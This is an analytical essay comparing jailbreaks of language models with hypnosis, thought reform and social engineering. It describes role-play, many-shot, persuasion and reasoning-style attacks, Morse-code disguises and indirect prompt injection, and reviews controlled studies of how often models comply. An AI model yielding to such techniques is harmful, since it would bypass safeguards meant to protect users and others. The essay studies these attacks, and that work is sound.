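# Hypnosis, coercive persuasion and social engineering compared with jailbreaks of language models

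## What a jailbreak is and what it is compared with

A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are technical and use scrambled spelling or strings of characters found by computer search. Many others use ordinary prose to tell the model a story, argue with it or flatter it. These resemble the ways people get others to act against their own judgment. People have long believed that hypnotists, indoctrinators, interrogators and confidence tricksters have this power, and psychologists have spent decades finding out how much of it is real. If models and people fail in the same way, protections that work for people are worth trying on models, but they may do nothing if only the wording is similar.

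### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers build this ability in pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting "base model" has learned facts, grammar and a great deal about how people treat each other in writing, including what a swindler says and how the victim answers. It does not consistently help users or refuse requests. After a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, since both sequences are common on the web.

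Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, illustrates the usual sequence with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Developers first train the base model on a small, carefully written set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developers use their choices to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. Refusal training belongs to this stage and rewards the model for politely declining certain requests.

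Such a refusal is a learned tendency, not a rule in the program, so a model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in the next. The training does not necessarily remove the knowledge that the model declines to share, and attackers try to extract it.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, but its context changes. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes its next word. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has added and, in recent systems, the model's own written reasoning. The context is gone when the user clears the conversation. NIST attributes many weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A clerk can recognize a manager's memo by its letterhead and the tray it came in, but a model has to tell sources apart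 within a single run of text.

Companies also put safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. These smaller AI systems monitor a conversation and block a reply when the request or the answer appears dangerous. Anthropic uses "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks. A comparison with people needs the narrower sense, in which the model's own trained refusal fails, because bypassing a classifier is more like getting past a guard than persuading the person being guarded.

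Even in the narrower sense, it is not always clear what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026) includes a reaction from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the government's report. She said the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and she described this as the model working as intended. Anthropic called it a borderline case and trained a new classifier against it. If the model should have agreed to repair the code, it is hard to say which safeguard the researchers had bypassed.

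### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak comes from the model's own user, whereas in an indirect prompt injection a third party plants the hostile text in a web page, email or document that the model processes while working for the user. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox may find a message with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. NIST makes the same distinction and notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

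People do not always distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, he criticized the agency for classifying one as a form of the other. According to the glossary of the programming site Real Python, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, still counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

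When comparing jailbreaks with the manipulation of people, who sends the message matters more than what the attack is called. A scammer who phones a bank is an outsider, and the bank has taught its clerks to be wary of outsiders. A jailbreaker is the user, whom the developers trained the model to help, and so starts with some of the cooperation that the scammer has to win.

### The cases

Three kinds of jailbreak have an obvious human counterpart. In a role-play jailbreak, the user has the model speak as a character, or inside a story, to which the usual limits supposedly do not apply. In a many-shot jailbreak, the user fills the context with examples of an assistant granting harmful requests, then adds their own request. In a persuasion jailbreak, the user offers reasons or applies pressure of the kind that sways people, such as an expert's authority, praise or a deadline.

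In hypnosis, one person suggests experiences or actions to another, usually after a routine that focuses attention. Coercive persuasion means changing someone's professed beliefs by controlling their surroundings, company and information while they cannot easily leave. Interrogation pressure means using tactics such as isolation or repeated accusation to get a suspect to confess. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access, usually with a pretext, which is a false story about who is asking and why.

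Role-play jailbreaks are most naturally compared with hypnosis, many-shot jailbreaks with indoctrination, and persuasion jailbreaks with confidence tricks. The closest parallel to interrogation is a user who keeps telling a model that its answer is wrong.

This selection makes jailbreaks look more like human influence than they are as a whole, because it includes only the ones that resemble it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, several of which have little to do with human influence. One family disguises the request by misspelling or splitting its words, and another buries it in a long or complicated task. NIST also includes automated searches for character strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The size of the effects, the conditions under which they appear and what stops them are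 more informative than the resemblance.

### What influence can change

Suppose a bank clerk sends a large sum to a stranger's account at a caller's request. The clerk may believe that the caller is the head of finance. The caller has then changed the clerk's beliefs about the situation but not the clerk's values, since the transfer would be proper if the belief were true. Or the clerk's values may have changed over months, so that the clerk now thinks the caller's cause deserves the money more than the bank does. A tired or hurried clerk may not have stopped to ask whether the transfer was in order, although a moment's thought would have prevented it. A clerk under threat may comply only outwardly, making the transfer while knowing that it is wrong.

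The bank's records would look the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Calling the head of finance back on a known number exposes a false belief but does little about a threat. A compulsory pause helps the hurried clerk but does not make the convert any less determined.

Psychologists have long distinguished outward from inward change. In the early 1950s Herbert Kelman identified compliance, identification and internalisation as three processes of influence. Kelman wanted to specify when a change is temporary and superficial, and when it lasts and becomes part of a person's beliefs and values. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* describes the doctoral research behind this work, which compared seventh-grade students' public conformity to a persuasive message with their private acceptance of it, measured by a later questionnaire. The three processes do not include separate categories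 for deception about the facts or failure to reflect, but both matter a good deal for fraud and perhaps for jailbreaks.

The same division can be applied to a model with some care. A false claim in the context, such as that the user is a nurse, can serve as a false belief. Self-checking would fail if the model continued a character or a pattern and the request never triggered the trained refusal. An ordinary prompt cannot cause a lasting change of values, because it does not change the stored parameters, and whatever a jailbreak changes disappears with the context. Outward compliance is the hardest of the four to apply, because it requires some difference between what the model writes and what it would otherwise represent as true or right. Kelman's method cannot establish that difference, since a model's answers to a questionnaire are more text from the same context, so researchers have to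 examine its written reasoning or its internal activity instead.

### Why a success rate needs a control

Experiments on jailbreaks usually report a compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model carried out the request. This rate alone is weak evidence of the technique's effect. If, hypothetically, a model complies in 60% of conversations where the user flatters it first and in 55% of otherwise similar conversations without flattery, then flattery accounts for five percentage points. This difference is called the lift. Most of the compliance came from the model's tendency to grant the request anyway. The two sets of conversations have to match in length, tone, subject and everything else except the technique, or the lift will include the effects of other differences. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues,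 2026) paired its prompts in this way across 126,000 conversations.

Choosing the wrong control can reverse a finding. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) studied a sales tactic in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Jordan gave nine models 60 small requests each for a damning opinion about some class of institution, and counted an answer as compliance only if two AI judges from other companies agreed. Each model received each small request on its own, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a larger version designed to draw a refusal.

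Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the small request 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 0.3% when a harmless question came first, and 13.8% when the larger request came first. Making the larger request first therefore seems to raise compliance by 13.5 points compared with the harmless question, but it lowers compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly. The choice between these two baselines would change the conclusion for five of the nine models. Asking directly is the right baseline for judging whether the tactic helps an attacker. The other settings help show where a gain comes from, and Jordan also ran a version for this purpose in which the model first refused an unrelated request.

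A small lift may reflect an easy request rather than a weak technique, because a technique cannot add more than ten percentage points where the model already complies 90% of the time. Studies also differ in what they count as success, and an unkind opinion about an institution is much less serious than a usable weapon design. Anthropic observed in the summer of 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Experiments on people need the same caution, because someone who does a strange thing under hypnosis might have done it without hypnosis if an experimenter had asked.

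### The rival answers

One view is that jailbreaks exploit an extreme form of a human weakness. A model could plausibly have acquired this weakness in training. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have already said, and a model that learns to predict such writing learns those patterns too. Human raters then reward answers that sound polite and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues, who give this account, call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human social response without implying human experience.

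This view makes testable predictions. Tactics that influence people should also influence models, and in roughly the same order of strength, so a tactic that barely works on people should not be the most effective one against models. If warning people about a tactic or having them check with a second person protects them, something similar should also protect models.

The rival view is that jailbreaks are a different kind of failure that happens to come in human words. If so, models should fall for some inputs that don't affect people and resist some that do. NIST lists Morse code among the disguises that can carry a request past refusal training, though it wouldn't make a person more willing to give away a secret. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied attacks in which planted text imitates the style of a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove that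 style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, as Willison reports, although a human reader would hardly notice the change.

Jordan's experiment fits neither view neatly. A refused large request raised compliance on four of the five Anthropic models, by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5, but lowered it by 15.5 points on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and by 23 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a tactic from human psychology does affect these models, but the direction of the effect depends largely on the model family. In human studies, the tactic slightly raises compliance on average but backfires when the opening request is excessive. The Google model and Opus 5, by contrast, moved in opposite directions even though they received identical requests and started from similar rates of compliance.

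People and models may also be alike as targets, with only the attacker's access differing. Someone attacking a model can clear the conversation after a refusal, leaving no trace of the attempt, and can rehearse on an identical copy. A fraudster who repeatedly calls the same clerk can't start afresh, because the clerk remembers the earlier calls and talks to colleagues. A modest weakness that people and models share would then look enormous in models. If so, most of the gap should close when researchers compare a single attempt on a person with a single attempt on a model. Access could also explain part of the gap under either of the other views, so the lift on a first attempt is a better measure of similarity than the number of attackers who eventually succeed.

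## Hypnosis and the snake and acid experiments

A hypnotist usually begins with an induction, a routine in which the person relaxes, closes their eyes and concentrates on the hypnotist's voice. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, for example that one arm is growing heavy, that a mosquito is buzzing nearby, or that the person will forget the session until they hear a signal. Someone who responds strongly feels the arm sink by itself and may hear the mosquito. A posthypnotic suggestion takes effect after the session, when the person does what the hypnotist asked, sometimes without remembering the instruction.

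The feeling that a response is involuntary distinguishes hypnosis from ordinary obedience. It also helps explain the popular belief that a hypnotist can take over someone's will, since a person who feels unable to stop an arm from sinking might also seem unable to resist firing a gun.

The induction itself adds little to people's response to suggestion. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, put the increase at around 10% and attribute even that to the word "hypnosis". Imaizumi and Suzuki (2025), in *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, played recorded suggestions over the internet in an artificial voice, without hypnosis. They analysed the ratings of 261 people, who scored each experience from 0 (nothing unusual) to 5 (as if it were real). The average was 2.97 for a hand growing heavy, 1.77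 for the mosquito and 0.65 for music that was not playing. People felt changes in their own bodies much more readily than they heard or saw things that weren't there.

### Who responds

Hypnotisability is how strongly a person responds to suggestions on a standard scale. The Stanford scales test one person at a time and take about an hour, and the Harvard Group Scale adapts them for groups. *Intimate relationships and hypnosis* lists all twelve suggestions in the Harvard scale. They increase in difficulty, starting with letting the head drop and closing the eyes and ending with a posthypnotic suggestion and amnesia. A person passes or fails each one, and the paper counts nine or more passes as high hypnotisability.

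About 10 to 15% of people score high, a similar share score low, and the rest fall in between (Gallardo and Chetri, 2026, *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration*). These shares are approximate, because the people who take the Harvard scale may not represent the general population well (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024, *HGSHS-5:G*). A person's score changes little over life. Imaizumi and Suzuki found a correlation of 0.78 between scores taken a month apart, even on the scale without hypnosis.

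Studies of extreme hypnotic behaviour nearly always recruit from the top of this range, so they provide little evidence about what a hypnotist could do with an average person, let alone with a stranger who scores near zero.

### Three explanations of the feeling of involuntariness

Some researchers think hypnosis divides the mind. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* describes one such theory, dissociated control, in which communication breaks down between the systems that carry out actions and the systems that monitor them, so a hypnotized person moves an arm without the usual sense of having moved it. Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of an altered state, since induction alone changes activity in frontal and thalamic areas. But these changes don't show that someone has lost the ability to refuse, and close concentration would presumably change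 brain activity too.

Social theories explain hypnosis without any special mechanism. People have ideas about how hypnotised subjects behave, they want to respond well, and they use strategies such as absorbing themselves in a fantasy that fits the suggestion. To show how much those ideas matter, the psychiatrist Martin Orne let some people watch hypnotised subjects whose dominant hand went rigid, a plausible symptom that nobody had previously observed in hypnosis. When he later hypnotised the people who had watched, they tended to develop the rigid hand too, as he recalls in *The simulation of hypnosis* (1971). According to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, researchers on both sides agree that hypnotised people report real changes in experience, so Orne's result does not mean that his subjects were faking.

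Cold control theory combines parts of both accounts, holding that the person acts intentionally but isn't aware of the intention. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* uses the mosquito as its example. To hear the mosquito, a person forms an intention to imagine one. Normally the person would also have a thought about that intention, roughly "I am imagining this". Without that thought, the buzzing seems to come from outside.

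The theories have different implications for acts a person would normally refuse. If hypnosis disconnects monitoring from action, the check that would stop such an act might fail. In cold control theory and most social theories, the person still forms the intention to act. If so, someone firmly opposed to an act should never begin it, and hypnosis could at most make people unaware that they had chosen to act. The standard scales can't settle this because they use acts nobody objects to, such as lowering an arm.

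### Rattlesnakes, acid and the missing comparison

The argument over dangerous suggestions goes back at least to the 1880s, when two French schools of hypnosis took opposite sides. Hippolyte Bernheim and his colleagues in Nancy thought a hypnotised person would carry out any suggestion like an automaton. Jean-Martin Charcot's school at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris held that even deeply hypnotised people would refuse suggestions they found disagreeable.

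The French psychologist Pierre Janet told a story from the Salpêtrière that fits Charcot's view. Before an audience of judges and magistrates, a hypnotised woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar. After the visitors left, the students told her that she was alone and would undress, and she woke up at once. Orne retells the episode in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (1972) and concludes that at some level she could tell a pretended murder from a real embarrassment.

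Later experimenters replaced the rubber daggers with things that could do harm. In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland asked two deeply hypnotised people to pick up a coil of rope, which was actually a live rattlesnake. One reached for it immediately and was stopped only by a sheet of invisible glass, while the other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more people reached for the snake even though Rowland hadn't disguised it. Two threw sulphuric acid at an assistant after Rowland had told them how dangerous it was. Rowland then asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, and all but one were frightened and would not go near its box.

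P. C. Young repeated the work and published the results in 1952. Seven of eight hypnotised people handled snakes and threw nitric acid, though the same people recoiled from these acts when awake. Taken alone, these results suggest that hypnosis had overcome a strong refusal.

But Rowland and Young put heavy pressure on the hypnotised subjects and much less on the people who were awake. Orne thought this difference might account for the whole result, because an experimenter's insistence gives a subject evidence about the danger. In *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis* (1962), he imagines an experimenter who calls a capsule poisonous and then makes it clear that the subject really is meant to swallow it. Since no responsible scientist would poison a volunteer, the more convincingly the experimenter insists, the more likely the subject is to conclude that the capsule is harmless or that an antidote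 is ready.

### Demand characteristics and simulating subjects

"Demand characteristics" was Orne's term for the cues from which subjects infer what is expected of them in an experiment. These include the experimenter's words and tone of voice, the laboratory, and whatever the subject has heard about such studies. Agreeing to take part in an experiment also changes how people respond to a request. When asked to do five push-ups, acquaintances who had agreed to do Orne a favour usually replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to be in an experiment replied "Where?"

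Experimenters have difficulty finding a task so pointless that subjects will refuse to do it. Orne gave people stacks of paper covered in random digits and told them to add up the rows, tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces and begin the next. They continued for longer than the experimenters were willing to watch.

Demand characteristics may even change what people feel. Lush and colleagues tested this with the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one until the rubber hand seems to be the person's own. Among 353 people, those who were more hypnotisable reported stronger illusions, even when the two hands were stroked out of time, a control condition that isn't supposed to produce the illusion. The evidence is a correlation, and an attempt to change people's expectations directly failed. Still, it suggests that people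 who sense what an experimenter wants may come to experience it, which makes it harder to separate real effects from mere cooperation.

To find out what the setting alone could produce, Orne needed people who received the same cues as hypnotised subjects without being hypnotised. He used "simulating subjects", who pretended to be hypnotised. He chose people who had repeatedly failed to respond to hypnosis, so that they wouldn't slip into it while acting. One experimenter told them to fool a second, who acted as the hypnotist. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending, so he couldn't treat the two groups differently.

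It was essential that the hypnotist not know who was pretending. When he knew, simulators felt foolish, smiled with embarrassment and asked whether they were doing all right. When he did not, they were so convincing that Orne, to his surprise, could not pick them out. He could easily list simulators' mistakes when he watched them perform for colleagues, but he still couldn't tell who was pretending when he was the hypnotist again. The standard signs of deep hypnosis, including tolerance of pain, did not distinguish simulators from hypnotized subjects.

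### The experiment in Sydney

Orne took this method to the University of Sydney in 1960. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) followed Young's procedure with six highly hypnotisable students and six simulators. Frederick Evans selected and prepared the subjects, and Orne tried to hypnotise them all without knowing which were simulators.

Each subject sat in front of a large wooden box with a window. Orne told the subject that they would have an irresistible urge to do whatever he said, then asked them to take out a coin, a piece of chalk, a harmless gecko and a harmless tree snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put a red-bellied black snake, whose bite could kill an untreated victim, into the box. Orne told the subject to pick it up by the middle. A sheet of glass had silently come down over the window, so anyone who reached for the snake hit it instead.

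For the next task, Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a dish and let the subject watch it dissolve a copper coin for about a minute. The subject then had to take the coin out of the real acid with a bare hand as fast as possible and plunge the hand into soapy water. While Orne washed the subject's hand, someone swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then revealed Evans sitting at the far end of the box, told the subject that they were furious with Evans, and ordered them to throw the acid in his face.

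Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending. With some, Orne behaved as though they would of course comply, as he had with the hypnotised subjects. With others, he copied Rowland's more casual comparison and conveyed that he expected them to refuse.

| People asked | How the experimenter asked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | Expected compliance and pressed those who hesitated | Five attempted every task; the sixth never reached the dangerous ones |
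| Six simulating students | The same, since Orne did not know who was simulating | All six attempted every task |
| Six students awake | As similar as possible, with compliance expected | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of the five refused the venomous snake |
| Six other students awake | Expected refusal and pressed less | Three reached for the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |
| The five compliant hypnotised students, awake the next day | Asked whether they would be willing | Two attempted the snake and threw the acid; another took out the coin |
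| Academic colleagues outside any formal experiment | Showed them the tasks informally and tried to persuade them | All refused, even to take the coin from the acid |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of the gecko, so Orne and Evans stopped before the dangerous tasks. Being chosen for deep hypnosis therefore did not guarantee that a student would complete the procedure, but her case is not an example of refusing a dangerous request, because she never received one.

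The first row repeats Young's finding, but the second removes most of the reason to attribute it to hypnosis. Hypnosis seems to raise compliance with the acid tasks from one in six to five in six when the baseline is the awake students whom Orne expected to refuse. It does not raise compliance when the baseline is the simulators. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion, as in Jordan's experiment on language models, and here the baselines differ mainly in what the experimenter led people to expect.

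Simulators had a motive that ordinary subjects lack, since they were trying to fool an expert and refusing might have given them away. The awake students whom Orne expected to comply were not playing a role, but most of them did the acid tasks too. The earlier tasks with the coin, chalk and harmless reptiles may also have led people towards the dangerous requests by small steps. Orne and Evans tried leaving the harmless tasks out, but they had misunderstood each other about how hard to press these subjects, so the mixed results are little help.

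### Why people put their hands in acid

Afterwards, most of those who had complied told the experimenters that they had felt quite safe. They had found the tasks unpleasant, and some had been very uneasy, but they knew they were in a university experiment and assumed that responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Some thought the snake had no venom left. Others doubted that the acid was real, even as they put a hand in it, or expected Evans to duck. One believed that Evans was only an image produced by mirrors.

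The subjects still used their judgment. They worked out, from who was asking and where, that the request couldn't be as dangerous as it looked, and they were mostly right. Glass protected them from the snake, and the liquid they threw was harmless. The acid around the coin was real, but the experimenters had planned for the contact to be brief and for the hand to go straight into soapy water.

These interviews would be weak evidence by themselves, because people can invent reasons for what they have already done. They are more believable because the colleagues, who were not in the role of experimental subjects, refused to put a hand in the same acid. The comparison is imperfect, since the colleagues also differed from the students in other ways and Orne asked them informally. But Orne could largely decide in advance whether awake students would comply by conveying what he expected, which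 supports the same explanation. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments also show how far people go when an experimenter insists, since many gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks.

In the terms used for the bank clerk, the experimenters changed people's beliefs about the situation or relied on existing ones. Nothing suggests that the students had come to approve of throwing acid at people, or that they believed it would burn Evans's face when they threw it.

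### What the experiment could not show

Orne and Evans wrote that their study allowed no conclusion about whether hypnosis can make people do harm. The simulators had carried out every task, so hypnosis couldn't have increased compliance. Measuring an effect would require a task that nearly everyone refuses under the same pressure without hypnosis, and six people per group would be too few to detect a modest difference.

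Hypnosis also seemed to change the experience. The hypnotised students recalled feeling passive and not particularly concerned about the consequences, and they said the tasks disturbed them more when they were awake the next day. Simulators seemed more hesitant about the snake but threw the acid more violently, sometimes hurling the container as well. The observer who rated these differences knew which students were simulating, so he may have seen what he expected. Even so, the simulators' convincing imitation does not show that the hypnotised students were faking, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

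Orne doubted that a laboratory could provide a fair test. A subject who recognises an experiment will assume that it has safeguards, however alarming the task, and an experimenter who insists only strengthens that assumption. A realistic test would therefore have to hide that it was an experiment and give the hypnotist something to gain. Orne sketched one in which a graduate student invites a volunteer home, hypnotises them and tells them to steal the paper for an exam that the student must pass to get a doctorate. If simulators refused or reported the student while hypnotised volunteers stole the paper, hypnosis would have had an effect that pretence could not explain. Orne thought ethical limits made such a rigorous test unlikely.

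The psychologist Milton Kline came closest when he arranged for a lawyer under hypnosis to expose himself in what appeared to be a public place, after police had secretly kept the public away. Some hypnotists got the lawyer to do it and others failed, and the only one who succeeded with a direct suggestion already had a relationship with him. Nobody tried to persuade him without hypnosis, so the case has no baseline. The lawyer had also volunteered for a study of hypnosis and the law, which might have led him to suspect that someone was protecting him.

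A hypnotist might also use deception, for instance by telling someone that a pistol is a cigarette lighter and asking for a light, so that the person never knowingly does anything wrong. Orne doubted that such illusions are complete. A hypnotised person who can't see a chair because of a suggestion will still walk around it, so some part of them has probably registered it. The examples of the lawyer and the chair don't settle the larger question, but they are evidence against the view that a hypnotised person is a helpless automaton.

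By 1972 Orne was confident enough to reject the idea that hypnosis has a unique power to compel people to do things they find repugnant. He compared it to group pressure or a small amount of alcohol. Someone who has had one drink may say what they wouldn't say sober, partly because "I was drunk" will serve as an excuse, and hypnosis can provide a similar one. Orne once watched a counsellor at a boys' camp hypnotise a kitchen worker. The next day the worker, probably enjoying himself, interrupted the camp director's Sunday service to announce loudly that his moustache looked atrocious and had to go.

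This comparison explains a good deal without assuming that hypnosis disables refusal. But it goes further than the Sydney results support, since an experiment that can't test whether hypnosis compels people can't rule it out. Orne's confidence rested mostly on clinical observations and on how few crimes had been plausibly attributed to hypnosis.

### The Hardrup case

The best-known of these crimes took place in Denmark. Palle Hardrup robbed a bank in 1950, and in 1951 he killed two bank employees while attempting another robbery. Hardrup had shared a prison cell with Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, who had hypnotised him, and the prosecution argued that Nielsen was behind the crimes. Nielsen received a life sentence and complained to the European human rights institutions that his trial had been unfair. In *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe found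 no violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to its resolution, Nielsen was sentenced for planning and instigating the crimes "by various means including hypnosis".

Orne, however, wrote that the court declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the crimes and convicted Nielsen as an accomplice. The resolution is better evidence of the grounds for the conviction, and it plainly includes hypnosis among them. The two accounts are compatible only if the court accepted that Nielsen had used hypnosis but did not decide how much it had contributed. The Committee was judging whether Nielsen had received a fair trial, not whether hypnosis can make someone kill.

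Factors other than hypnosis could explain what Hardrup did. According to Orne, the two men had been extremely close for years and shared a delusional plan to save Denmark from communism, with Hardrup as its benevolent dictator. Nielsen presented the robbery as a way to raise money for their party. He also chose the woman whom Hardrup married. The court found Hardrup insane at the time of the crime. Hardrup could have robbed the bank without being hypnotized because he believed he had to do it to save his country, although hypnosis may have strengthened that belief or Nielsen's influence over him.

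Much of the evidence for hypnosis also came from psychiatric examination of Hardrup, some of it while he was deeply hypnotised. Orne warned that people recalling events under hypnosis often make things up without realising it and sometimes lie. Hardrup's memories are therefore poor evidence of exactly what Nielsen had suggested to him. Nobody could test whether his relationship with Nielsen would have led him to rob the bank without hypnosis.

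Orne was less sure how to explain a German case that began in 1921. A schoolteacher lost large sums to a neighbour who hypnotised him and, to test this power over him, suggested that he shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the elbow and thought it was an accident. Their relationship might have explained the fraud, but Orne could find no convincing motive for the shooting apart from the suggestion. Nobody had properly verified the account, and here too it depended heavily on what the teacher recalled under hypnosis.

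Orne found no documented case in which a stranger had hypnotised someone and compelled them to commit a crime. Hypnosis is easy to learn, and stage performers and quack healers have used it for generations, so he reasoned that courts would have seen more such crimes if they were possible. This is a fair argument that hypnosis is not a common and powerful criminal method, but it doesn't rule out rare cases that nobody recognised. The German schoolteacher began to suspect that he had been hypnotised only after his arrest, when a prison warder mentioned that the neighbour had been boasting about it.

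## Indoctrination in prison camps and religious workshops

Nielsen's long, close relationship with Hardrup may have mattered more than the hypnosis. In the early 1950s, many Americans feared that Communist governments had learned to change people's beliefs by confining them and controlling whom they saw. The journalist Edward Hunter called this "brainwashing", from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind. The official Chinese term translates as "thought reform" or "ideological remolding".

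Researchers have studied the use of such methods on prisoners in China and Korea, who could not leave. They have also studied workshops to which the Unification Church invited young people in the 1970s. These guests were free to leave, and most of them went home.

### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes interviews that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton conducted during a seventeen-month stay in Hong Kong that began in 1954. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had just come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. Most of the Westerners were missionaries. The Chinese authorities had accused them of spying, usually on flimsy or invented evidence, and held them for one to five years. Lifton typically spent 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of release, and visited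 many of them again three or four years later.

One of them, a French doctor, had spent three and a half years in prison. Five days after crossing the border, he asked whether Lifton stood on the "people's side" or the "imperialists' side".

Thought reform combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", with re-education in Communist doctrine. Its organisers saw it as a cure. Mao Zedong compared it to an operation for appendicitis, in which the doctor cuts to save the patient.

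Lifton lists eight features of such an environment. The most basic is "milieu control", which means controlling everything people hear, read, write and say, and eventually affects how they think in private. The organisers also stage events that appear spontaneous and attribute them to a higher purpose. They divide the world into the pure and the impure, so that everyone falls short and feels guilty, and they demand constant confession, which leaves nothing private. Nobody may question the doctrine, which claims the authority of both morality and science. Stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" cut off argument. The doctrine overrides a person's own experience, and the group decides who deserves to exist.

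This list describes how controlling a group is, not how well its methods work, so a group could have all eight features and convert hardly anyone. Lifton observed that milieu control is never complete, and that some people recite the correct phrases in public but privately look for better ones.

### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers returning from Korean prison camps in 1953, and later studied civilians who had been imprisoned in China. Schein, Schneier and Barker base *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) on 15 of these civilians, along with published memoirs and other reports. They chose people who had experienced the full force of thought reform, so their sample cannot show how often it worked. They offer their conclusions as hypotheses.

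Their model comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who had used it to study change in groups. It treats a belief or a refusal as a balance between opposing pressures. Honesty, pride and loyalty to friends may keep a prisoner from making a false confession, while fear, exhaustion and the wish to go home push the prisoner toward making one. An interrogator can increase the pressures to confess or weaken those against it, for example by convincing the prisoner that the confession would not really be a lie.

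"Unfreezing" means upsetting this balance until the prisoner wants to change. Guards interrupted prisoners' sleep for interrogations, chained some prisoners and made them stand or squat for long periods. But the better-run prisons focused on removing social support. They withheld letters or passed on only the unwelcome ones, allowed no news except from Communist sources, and used informers so that cellmates could not trust each other. Cellmates also did much of the persuading, in long sessions of accusation that they called "help", and one former prisoner said that isolation would have been far better.

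"Changing" means giving the prisoner a new way to see things. One American had resisted for two years when he began to think about a morning in November 1948. He had found a man dead of starvation on a friend's doorstep, and he remembered being more annoyed that his day was spoiled than sorry for the man. He took this as proof that he was too selfish to know whether he was harming others, and came to accept that he was guilty of espionage. He had started to judge what he had done in China by his captors' definition of a crime, though he had learned nothing new about it. This is closer to a change of values than to being deceived about the facts.

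"Refreezing" means fitting the new belief into the rest of the person's life. The belief has to agree with how they see themselves, and people who matter to them have to approve of it. Prison officials could arrange this approval inside the cell, but they could not control what relatives and friends would say after the prisoner's release.

These officials often wanted more than outward compliance. A judge would usually accept a confession that seemed to come from real guilt, even if parts of it were absurd, but grew angry at one that was only meant to please him. Pretending could also affect the prisoner himself. One prisoner prepared false opinions hours in advance to satisfy his cellmates, then felt guilty about deceiving them, although he knew that everyone was playing a part. Another thought of his cellmates as hardly more than abstractions. Lying to them did not trouble him, and their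 shouting and kicking had little influence on him. Groups seem to have changed people mainly when those people cared what the group thought.

### American prisoners in Korea

The Chinese army used a milder version of thought reform on its prisoners in the Korean War. *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, reports that 4,428 of the 7,190 captured Americans survived. Many suffered from hunger, cold and dysentery, and on one march to a camp 500 of 700 men died.

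The number who collaborated depends on what counts as collaboration. The committee found that the armed forces could charge at most 192 survivors, or about one in 23, with serious offences against their comrades or their country. Schein used a much broader standard. The website Global Dashboard quotes him as saying that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese. A prisoner might first admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then read the list to a discussion group or over the radio. This resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one.

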